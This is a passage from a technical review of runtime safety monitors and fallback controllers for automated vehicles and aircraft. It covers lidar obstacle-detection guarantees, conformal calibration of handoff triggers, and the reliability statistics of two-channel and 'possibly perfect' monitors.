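### What the monitor has to measure

All of these proofs apply the switching rule to the true state of the system, but a real monitor has only measurements. Miller and colleagues point out that sensors usually yield a set of possible states, and the rule then has to hold for every state in the set. If the measurement of the car's speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the monitor has to assume 15.5 m/s, and the required distance grows from 28.1 to 29.7 m. If the distance measurement may also be wrong by 2 m, the monitor has to hand off when the measured distance is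 31.7 m.

The state also includes context. The fallbacks of Jäger and colleagues can recover from different states on a sharp bend than on a gentle one, so their monitor estimates the path's curvature from nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints filters out noise but can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend, and the monitor may then rely on a fallback that can't keep the vehicle on the road.

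In some of their proofs, Nigam and Talcott assume that the sensor error in a pedestrian's position grows in proportion to the distance, and they compensate by making the fallback brake harder. In their motorway example, a car at the "safer" level can misjudge its risk at two checks in a row before it breaks the distance rule. The checks are 0.1 s apart, so this covers a brief glitch.

Such allowances work only when the error has a known limit. If the lidar program misses the pallet altogether, *d* becomes the distance to whatever is behind it, and the inequality still holds until the car hits the pallet.

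## Guarantees when the system misperceives its surroundings

A monitor that takes its distances from the primary's list of objects doesn't need a separate sensor or a second perception program, but one perception error can then affect both the primary and the monitor. If the detector misses the pallet 20 m ahead and lists a lorry 80 m ahead as the nearest object, the monitor compares 80 m with the required 28.1 m. It applies the switching rule correctly to the wrong distance and leaves the primary in control.

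Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* that monitors for planning software depend on the perception system for their input. Their examples include Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from Intel and Mobileye.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, look for contradictions between the outputs of different perception modules. If a lidar detector lists a pallet and a camera detector does not, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. The number of faults these comparisons can identify depends on the system's redundancy. Buerkle and colleagues add a check that flags a vehicle whose reported speed does not match its change of position. This check can't find a missed pallet, which has no reported motion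 to examine, so they use a second sensor to look for missed objects. They accept that a monitor simpler than the primary can catch only some of its errors, so a guarantee has to specify which ones.

### A detector with a provable range

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses only one kind of error, in which the primary system fails to detect an obstacle at all. The paper reviews public investigation reports on four fatal crashes, and in each crash the automation had missed or ignored something in the car's path.

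The task is much simpler when limited to this error. A car can avoid a solid object without knowing what it is, so the monitor needs only the distance to the object and the line on the road that the car must not cross. If the monitor underestimates the distance, the car brakes early. Overestimates are dangerous, so their size needs a fixed upper limit.

For this task they analysed Depth Clustering, an existing program that uses geometry instead of a trained network. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction the program starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line from each return to the next. The slope is about 0° along a flat road and 90° up the face of a box. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in their tests), the program marks an obstacle.

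The program always detects the box when two neighbouring beams hit it. The line from the last return on the road to the first return on the box has some slope α, and the next line, between the two returns on the box, has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, which is far above the threshold. If just one beam hits the box, the program detects it only if α exceeds the threshold.

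Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a more distant obstacle has to be taller for two beams to hit it. The exact minimum height goes up and down as the obstacle moves from one beam to the next. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above all these values, which gives the condition *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*. For the 64-beam roof lidar in Waymo's public driving data, the exact minimum stayed below half a metre out to 75 m. A loaded pallet is usually taller than that, but an empty one is about 15 cm high.

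*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the method to air taxis. It uses a simplified, more cautious version that treats detection of an obstacle as guaranteed only when two consecutive returns come from that obstacle.

The guarantee holds only if every beam returns from the first solid thing it hits, which may not happen in rain, fog or dust, or with very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough to catch a beam, which for the Waymo lidar means just under 18 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof lidar can't cover the nearest 6.7 m.

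Bansal and colleagues checked the program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected each one and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. In the other ten, the program had split one vehicle into two objects, which left no real misses among the 163.

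This supports the proof, but less strongly than 7,565 independent cases would, because the count includes the same vehicle again in successive frames. The team also judged its own program's possible misses, and the sample included no bad weather.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full program that would run in a car also groups returns and filters out noise, and a filter that wrongly discards a few returns could remove a pallet that the proven step had found.

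### Safe speed and the override

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete fallback system around this detector. The monitor compares the obstacles found by the lidar program with those found by the primary whenever either list changes. If the primary has missed an obstacle, the monitor calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes if they could.

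The monitor does not intervene over an obstacle that the primary has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the primary misses it, the monitor brakes the car. Once the primary detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues accept this because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the lidar program can't determine which is worse. The guarantee is therefore narrower than guarantees based on a switching rule, which hold whatever the primary commands.

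The detection range determines how fast the car may drive. Let *D* be the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. Let *a* be the braking deceleration and *L* the longest delay before braking starts. Solving the braking inequality for a car at constant speed gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In their simulation, braking was 7.5 m/s², the delay was 0.01 s and the obstacle was 0.75 m high, like the back of a saloon car. The formula then gives 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. That speed implies that *D* is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The spacing of the lidar's 32 beams, rather than its range, limits the speed.

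The formula's assumed delay of 10 ms looks optimistic. In the measurements, obstacle detection took up to 38 ms and the check for missed obstacles up to 10 ms. Using the combined 48 ms lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, and waiting another 0.1 s for a fresh lidar scan would lower it to 16.7 m/s.

Weather matters more. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, here 10 m, which would lower the safe speed to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth, or 1 m. That is less than the 3.9 m at which the simulated lidar's lowest beam meets the road, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The car also needs an estimate of its lidar's current range, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

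The design was tested in a driving simulator by deleting the obstacle from the primary's output. The tests covered eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 m, with ten repetitions in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. One configuration braked fully from the start, as a comparison. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the car protected by the design had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately. Some collisions were unavoidable for both, since a car needs 15 m to stop from 15 m/s and some runs began 10 m from the obstacle. Above 17.71 m/s, the protected car collided more often than the one that braked immediately.

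### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Buerkle and colleagues warn that in systems with redundant channels, the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves. *Perception Simplex* has this problem. The lidar program has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for a parked vehicle in the next lane. The primary channel usually has that information, but certification standards keep unverified learned outputs out of the safety layer.

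In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal and colleagues argue that the monitor may use some of these outputs. Their monitor takes lane boundaries from the primary. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

Their argument treats the driving software as a graph. An arrow from one part to another means that the second depends on the first, and an error travels along each arrow with some probability. Lane detection and obstacle detection both feed the planner. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the plan unsafe, and *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it. The new design adds an arrow from lane detection to the monitor, and *f*₃ is the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. The probability of an unsafe plan is then:

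| What has failed | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | *f*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | *f*₁ | *f*₁ | *f*₁ |
| Both | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | *f*₁ | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ |

The zeros in the top row represent the guarantee that the new design is as safe as the old one if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. The theorem requires the borrowed output to be independent of obstacle detection, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other.

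The monitor in *Perception Simplex* is not allowed to use outputs from upstream of obstacle detection. Suppose a learned step cleans the sensor data before the obstacle detector uses it, and erases the pallet. *Perception Simplex* still brakes, because its monitor works from separate lidar data. If the monitor also relied on the cleaned data, one error could hide the pallet from both the detector and the monitor, and the top row would no longer be zero. Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs downstream of obstacle detection, such as the planned path, because feeding them back would create a loop that their model can't represent.

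The bottom row shows the new design's extra risk. Bansal and colleagues call it marginal, but the formula allows it to be large. For example, if *f*₁ = 0.05, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.8, the probability of an unsafe plan when both functions fail is about 90% without a monitor, 5% with *Perception Simplex* and 73% with *Synergistic Simplex*. If a lane error always misleads the monitor, so that *f*₃ = 1, the monitor gives no protection when both functions fail.

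They defend the choice by comparing lane detection to the brakes. Every design of this kind assumes that the brakes work, and a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway. But a brake failure would disable both designs, while a lane error disables only the newer monitor. A half-second lane error may do no harm on an empty road, but if it moves a missed pallet into the next lane on the monitor's map, the car may not brake in time.

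### Two outputs of one network

How often both functions fail together depends on how separate they are. In the experiments, both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network that turns camera images and lidar data into object detections, lane estimates and driving commands. Bansal and colleagues state that the independence condition holds for this network.

It holds under their definition if each output counts as one node in the graph. Neither the lane estimate nor the object list is computed from the other, so no chain of arrows connects them. But the definition permits a common source, and the paper describes lane and obstacle detection as using the same sensor inputs. Networks of this kind usually also compute their outputs from shared early layers.

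Drawing the shared layers as a separate node shows the weakness. They are upstream of obstacle detection, so the rule against upstream outputs bars the monitor from using their output directly. But they also feed lane detection, which now feeds the monitor. An error in the shared layers can therefore hide the pallet from the primary and also reach the monitor through the lane estimate. This is the kind of path the rule is meant to prevent, except that it passes through lane detection first.

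The theorem remains true, because it covers only cases in which lane detection is correct. But lane errors may be more likely when the system misses an obstacle. Glare or a dirty camera could cause both errors, as could roadworks where old markings cross new ones and equipment stands in the lane. The definition rules out one function causing the other to fail, but ruling out correlated failure, where something else causes both to fail, requires separate evidence. The case for the monitor would be stronger if it took its lanes from a separate sensor and program.

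### Tests with replayed driving

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane-aware monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if the network had not detected the obstacle. This reproduces the effect of a confident error without requiring an image that causes one. They ran two scenes ten times with each of three designs.

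When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs. The two protected versions never hit it, but they did not complete the route because each of their runs ended once the car had braked to a stop.

When the obstacle stood in the next lane, no car hit it. The unprotected car completed every run, in 10.5 seconds on average. *Perception Simplex* completed one run in ten and the lane-aware version completed seven in ten, both in about 15 seconds. This gain is large, even for so few runs, and it comes from releasing the throttle where *Perception Simplex* would have braked to a stop.

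The safety result is weaker evidence for the new design because the tests assumed correct lane detection. They therefore included no case from the bottom row of the table, the only row in which the newer monitor is less safe than the older one. The scenes also had clear weather, good roads and no other traffic.

TransFuser++ can't replan when the monitor gives it a constraint, so the team tested that half of the design with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle that its primary had missed. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the monitor would brake. The two halves have not yet run together, even in simulation.

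Both designs assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, because this leaves more room to stop, but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car crossing a junction. Bansal and colleagues also assume that messages between the layers always arrive on time.

### Planning for the loss of perception

The lidar monitor works because an obstacle's existence is simple enough to verify separately. Some machines have no second source to check against. For example, an aircraft that uses a camera to find the centre of a taxiway may have no other sensor that measures its sideways position. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method for these machines that plans in advance for perception failures.

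In model predictive control (MPC), the controller calculates a sequence of commands for the next few seconds at every step, but carries out only the first. Sinha and colleagues first choose how much perception error the controller must tolerate. For a simulated taxiing aircraft, they allowed errors of up to 7° in heading and 1.3 m in sideways position. Allowing larger errors makes the aircraft more cautious in normal operation, while allowing smaller ones makes it hand over to the fallback more often.

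They also need a *recovery set*, which is a group of states in which the machine can stay safe using only the measurements it can still trust. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can stay safe without an obstacle detector, and a stopped aircraft can stay safe without locating the centre line. The recovery set is the fallback's destination, whereas the recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can succeed.

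The controller then calculates a task plan and a fallback plan at each step. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set without using the camera, despite any disturbance within known limits and any tolerable perception error up to that point. Both plans begin with the same command, so if the alarm sounds at the next step, the machine has already carried out the first part of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest. Mehmood and colleagues' stored plans work similarly, but their monitor relies on the machine's state being known.

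One simulated drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. With one controller, it kept a fallback plan for landing on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan for landing on the far side. With a second controller, it flew normally, looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road.

The safety theorem for this controller assumes that the alarm sounds by the time the perception error first exceeds the chosen limit, and that the other measurements, such as the aircraft's speed, are always accurate.

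### Calibrating the trigger on recorded faults

Sinha and colleagues trigger the fallback using an anomaly score, a number meant to rise when the input looks unfamiliar. For the aircraft, they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct images, and used the reconstruction error as the score. They chose the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with recorded ones without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

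The calibration uses recorded runs in which the true position is known. From each run with a fault, it takes only the score at the moment when the perception error first exceeded the limit. Scores within a run are closely related, but the runs are independent, so this gives the independent samples the method needs. The first fault is also the only one that matters, because the fallback then stays in control permanently.

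Suppose there are 50 such scores and the designer sets the risk level δ to 10%. The monitor counts the number of recorded scores, *G*, that are higher than a new image's score. If there are no ties, it sounds the alarm when (*G* + 1)/51 ≤ 0.9, that is, when *G* is 44 or less. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the recorded scores. The monitor misses the fault if its score falls in one of the six lowest positions, which has a probability of 6/51, or about 12%.

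The general bound on the probability of missing a fault is

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV,

where *n* is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the faults met in operation differ in distribution from the recorded ones. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

The bound applies to runs in which a fault occurs, so it directly limits missed handoffs. It holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. Strict limits also require many recorded faults, at least 100 for a limit of 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. With fewer, the monitor would have to sound the alarm all the time.

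In their test, the aircraft's perception network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the simulator added rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at risk levels down to 5%. At a risk level of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs with a handoff, it would have left the runway without one.

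### What the calibration assumes about future data

The 900 test runs had the same mix of weather and lighting as the 100 calibration runs, so they test the case in which TV is zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that TV is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with an alarm that knows the true perception error. They say nobody can tightly bound TV outside these conditions without further assumptions. If TV is 0.3, a designer who set δ at 5% can claim only that the monitor misses at most 35% of faults, plus the small term for the number of recordings.

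This matters most for confident errors. The anomaly score is designed to detect unfamiliar images, such as those taken in heavy rain, but the second network may give a pallet on a clear night about the same low score as an ordinary road. If the calibration runs contain many such errors, the method lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms. If they contain none, the effect of these errors is part of the TV term, and the designer has no way to calculate it. The lidar monitor's guarantee has no such term because its proof depends on the pallet's size and position, however unusual the image.

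Other conformal methods adjust the threshold during operation instead of assuming that conditions stay the same. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that the standard version becomes more cautious after each wrong prediction and less cautious after each right one. This keeps the average error rate near a target over a long period, but the method responds the same way to a near miss and a disaster. Their version reacts more strongly to errors that lead to more serious violations.

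A guarantee on the long-run average failure rate is weak for a fallback, because a system can meet it and still fail several times in a row. Methods that give this guarantee also need to measure the outcome of each prediction. If a car's detector misses a pallet and reports an empty lane, the car can't make that measurement until it reaches the pallet, unless another sensor detects the pallet first.

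## What probability theory says about a switch that rarely operates

A monitor that misses one demand in a hundred will usually pass a test of fifty demands. To find how many demands are enough, suppose the monitor misses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then handles *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that *p* is below a chosen limit, the test has to be so long that a monitor exactly at the limit would pass it at most 5% of the time:

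(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If a car needs the handoff once per 100,000 km, the formula gives these distances:

| Claimed limit on missed handoffs | Demands needed without a miss | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.9 million km |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 million km |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 million km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 billion km |

A test that allows for one miss needs about 4,740 demands to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. Improving the primary makes the test longer because demands on the monitor become rarer. If they occur only once per million kilometres, supporting the same limit takes 3 billion kilometres, even with no misses.

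As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, "95% confidence" here means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets the limit.

### What ordinary mileage shows

A fleet that has driven a million kilometres has probably met about ten demands. If the monitor handled all ten, the fleet's owner can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 26% of demands. A car with its monitor unplugged would have a 61% chance of driving 50,000 km without needing it.

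Counting the monitor's decisions instead of demands produces high but uninformative accuracy figures. At 50 km/h and ten decisions a second, a car's monitor makes 72 million decisions in 100,000 km. If the single demand in that distance lasts five seconds, a monitor that never intervenes is wrong 50 times and has an accuracy of 99.99993%. Ordinary driving is still a good test for false alarms, because the monitor could raise one at almost any moment.

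The log therefore has to separate missed handoffs from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the effect of not separating them. In one of their scenarios, a vehicle's monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which type of error it was needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred calculates that about a thousand times fewer are needed.

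An assessor who doesn't know the error types reaches the more optimistic answer because good monitors might almost never make one of the two types of error. Seeing that type even once is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad, but this evidence is missing from a log that doesn't record types. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of correct decisions restores the better-informed assessor's confidence.

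Sorting the log takes judgement as well. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, and the result depends on their model of the other road users.

Demands also come in clusters. Ten demands in one fog bank are weaker evidence than ten on different roads, but the formula counts them equally. Salako and Muhammad modelled this by letting each outcome depend on the previous one. When the assessor had any doubt about independence, a growing run of correct decisions at first raised the worst-case confidence and then lowered it towards zero, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

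Testers can produce demands much faster with simulation and fault injection, but the formula applies only if the mix of those demands matches the mix on the road.

### Earlier evidence and software changes

Evidence from design and verification can shorten the test. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and then calculate with the least favourable probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

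Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any test, that a monitor misses at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the miss rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 90% and just above 1 in 1,000 with probability 10%. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.99999/0.999, so the assessor needs about 750 successes instead of 3,000. If the initial confidence is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the assessor needs about 5,200 successes.

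Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for road deaths. To claim with 95% confidence that an automated car is as safe as human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%. They suggest that an assessor could base the higher confidence on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

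A software change weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the calculation for the old version started from a strong belief that the design had met its goal, while for the new version the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

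Updating the primary can affect the evidence for the monitor even if the monitor's code stays the same, because the retrained primary may make different errors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version. Moving an unchanged car to a new area is a milder case. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found that driving in the old area raises confidence in the new one, but the gain levels off.

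### Why the two failure rates cannot be multiplied

If the primary fails once in a thousand situations and the monitor misses once in a thousand, both fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and some situations are hard for both.

Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and that within each type of situation the two fail independently:

| Situation | Share | Primary fails | Monitor misses | Contribution to joint failures |
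|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0060 | 0.0005 |

The product of the two averages is about 0.0000066. The true rate of joint failure is about 0.0005, which is 76 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the hard situations.

The monitor's average miss rate is also misleading. It is 0.6% across randomly chosen situations, but the monitor catches only about 54% of the primary's failures, because 91% of them occur in hard situations, where it misses half. The 3,000 test demands therefore have to be errors the primary really makes, in the proportions in which it makes them.

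If a monitor with different weaknesses missed 0.6% of errors in easy situations and 0.1% in hard ones, its average would still be about 0.6%, but joint failures would be over 300 times rarer. A lidar monitor may come close to this pattern for a camera's errors at night, since lidar provides its own light, but probably not for errors in fog.

In general, the probability that both channels fail equals the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of those probabilities across situations. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that assessors seldom know this covariance and can't easily estimate it. Separate development doesn't make it zero. Experiments have shown that programs written by different teams for the same task can't be assumed to fail independently. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident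 failure probability* derives an upper bound for a software channel paired with a hardware one, but using it still requires knowing something about how much difficulty varies for the hardware.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to credibly claim that it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The other channel is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it never fails on a demand, however long it operates.

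Let *f* be the probability that the first channel fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the second channel is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so a system failure requires the first channel to fail and the second to be imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does.
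4. The second channel has a fault or it doesn't, whatever demand comes next. If *f* and *q* are known, finding out that it has one does not change the probability that the first channel fails on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with probability at most *f* × *q*.

Step 4 would not work for two fallible channels, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. But the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether a program contains a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the step with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. One urn holds every possible demand, and its black balls are the demands on which the first channel fails. The other holds every program the developers might have written for the second channel, and its black balls are the imperfect programs. The colour of the ball drawn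 from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

The product is a bound averaged over the assessor's uncertainty about whether the monitor is perfect, and it is easily mistaken for a fleet's failure rate. With *f* = 1/1,000 and *q* = 1/100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. But if every car runs the same monitor, either the monitor is perfect in all of them or they all have the same fault, and if they have the fault, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

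The two channels may also share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that such a cause exists and assume the system always fails if it does, so the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *f* × *q*. They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for *C*. With the values of *f* and *q* above, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing *f* and *q* further can at most roughly halve the bound, because it can't drop below *C*.

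### Unneeded activations

In a car, the primary drives all the time and the monitor only watches it, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound for this arrangement. If the primary makes dangerous errors at rate *F*, the rate of missed handoffs is at most *M* + *F* × *q*, where *M* is the rate of failures caused by shared parts, such as a common sensor.

False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor can cause them by itself and no other channel compensates. Their rate is at most *M*₂ + *A* × *q*₂, where *M*₂ again covers shared parts, *q*₂ is the probability that the monitor has any fault that causes false alarms, and *A* is how often a monitor with such a fault raises a false alarm.

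If the primary makes a dangerous error every 2,000 hours and *q* is 1%, the car misses at most one handoff per 200,000 hours, leaving shared parts aside. If *q*₂ is 10% and a faulty monitor brakes unnecessarily every 1,000 hours, false alarms occur at most once per 10,000 hours. At these bounds, false alarms would be 20 times as frequent as missed handoffs, and if each did a twentieth as much harm, the two would contribute equally to the risk. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor whose false alarms are harmful needs either a very small *q*₂, such as one in a million, or extensive testing to show that *A* is small.

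A monitor can mistake real data for a fault, as one did on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign that a data bus had failed, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm reset the bus, and the main displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

The other aircraft, an Airbus A340, was flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 when two of its engines ran out of fuel, although other tanks still held plenty. A fault in the active fuel computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

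### Uncertain beliefs and quasi-perfect channels

Nobody knows *f* and *q* exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the first channel fails in a test, the assessor may doubt whether the developers understood the task, and so doubt the second channel too.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives bounds that hold however strongly the assessor's beliefs about *f* and *q* are linked. The simplest rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that *f* is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 100, can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million.

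The remaining doubt has a large effect on the expected failure probability. With the same two beliefs, the bound on it is about 5%. The assessor has not ruled out any values beyond the two limits, so in the worst case there is a 5% chance that the first channel always fails and the second is certainly imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that *f* is at most 1 in 1,000 and *q* at most 1 in 10, the paper's formula lowers the bound to about 5 in a million, half the figure printed in the paper. A firm limit on how bad each channel could be can therefore help more than a stronger claim about how good it probably is.

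It is hard to collect evidence that a channel is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* draws on operating experience with earlier, similar systems. Testing the channel itself may not help, since Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even an infinite run of successes does not raise the probability of perfection, because a channel with a tiny failure probability would explain the run just as well.

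Their 2017 paper therefore replaces perfection with quasi-perfection, a failure probability below some tiny limit ε. The bound becomes ε(1 − *q*) + *f* × *q*, where *q* is now the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect. Successful tests do slowly reduce this *q*. In one example with ε set to one in a million, the bound on *q* fell from 10% to 4.7% after 1,000 tests and to 2.5% after 100,000.

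The right ε depends on how many demands the system will meet in its lifetime. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure. At the rate assumed above, a million cars that each drive 200,000 km would together meet 2 million demands. For a 99% chance of no failure across the fleet, ε would have to be about 5 in a billion. A monitor with an ε of 1 in 10,000, which would be quasi-perfect in the reactor, could fail about 200 times in the fleet.

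### Perfection in an open world

Whether a car's monitor can plausibly be called "possibly perfect" depends on what it has to do, and it has to perceive a world in which nobody can list every object and condition in advance.

The best candidates are monitors with a narrow task, such as the lidar program that Bansal and colleagues analysed. Engineers could prove that the code for its central step matches the geometry behind its guarantee. A claim that the code has no faults would then be about as credible as the same claim for other small, verified programs. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for such software. They also recommend monitoring simple properties taken from the system's safety case rather than from its detailed software requirements.

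But the same paper contains the main argument against extending the claim to perception. On Flight 903, the monitor worked as specified, but the specification was faulty because a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed bus. How well a measured property matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a question of reliability, not perfection. Step 4 of their proof fails for such a property because the same fog can make the primary miss the pallet and keep the lidar from measuring it.

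Experience with perception software supports this view. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows that protection software may be fault-free but says that the software of automated vehicles "cannot be expected to be fault-free", because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Salako and Muhammad assume that their monitor has some minimum error rate, and they cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used conventional safety monitors as a comparison on 100 driving plans, nine of them unsafe. Those monitors flagged between none and four of the nine. None of these systems is as narrow as the lidar program, but the evidence counts against calling driving monitors in general possibly perfect.

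The two positions are compatible if the claim of perfection covers only the program and a separate number covers the world. Let *u* be the share of the primary's dangerous errors that fall outside the monitor's stated conditions, such as those involving fog, dark surfaces or low obstacles. If the monitor misses all of these, and an imperfect program misses all the others too, the expected share of missed handoffs is at most

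*u* + (1 − *u*) × *q*.

With *u* at 5% and *q* at 1%, this is about 6%. Proving the program perfect would reduce it only to 5%.

Nobody can prove a value for *u* or calculate one from weather records, because it depends on where the primary goes wrong. If fog covers 1% of the driving but causes half of the primary's dangerous errors, *u* is at least 50%. Showing with 95% confidence that *u* is below 1 in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 real errors by the primary, all within the monitor's conditions.

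Assessors who give up the claim of perfection have to judge directly how dependent the channels' failures are. In another paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo let them state a probability that the failures of two fallible channels are "not worse than independence". For a camera and a lidar that both perform poorly in fog, assessors would find it hard to defend a high probability without first measuring how often the monitor catches the camera's actual errors.

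## Dataset tests of monitors for confident errors

The easiest way to measure how often a monitor catches a network's errors is to run both on recorded images that people have already labelled. A tester can then count the network's errors and check which ones the monitor flagged. Most such tests count all errors together, though, so a monitor can score well overall while missing every confident error.

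### What a confidence score measures

In the softmax layer, the number for class *k* depends on the raw scores *z* of all the classes:

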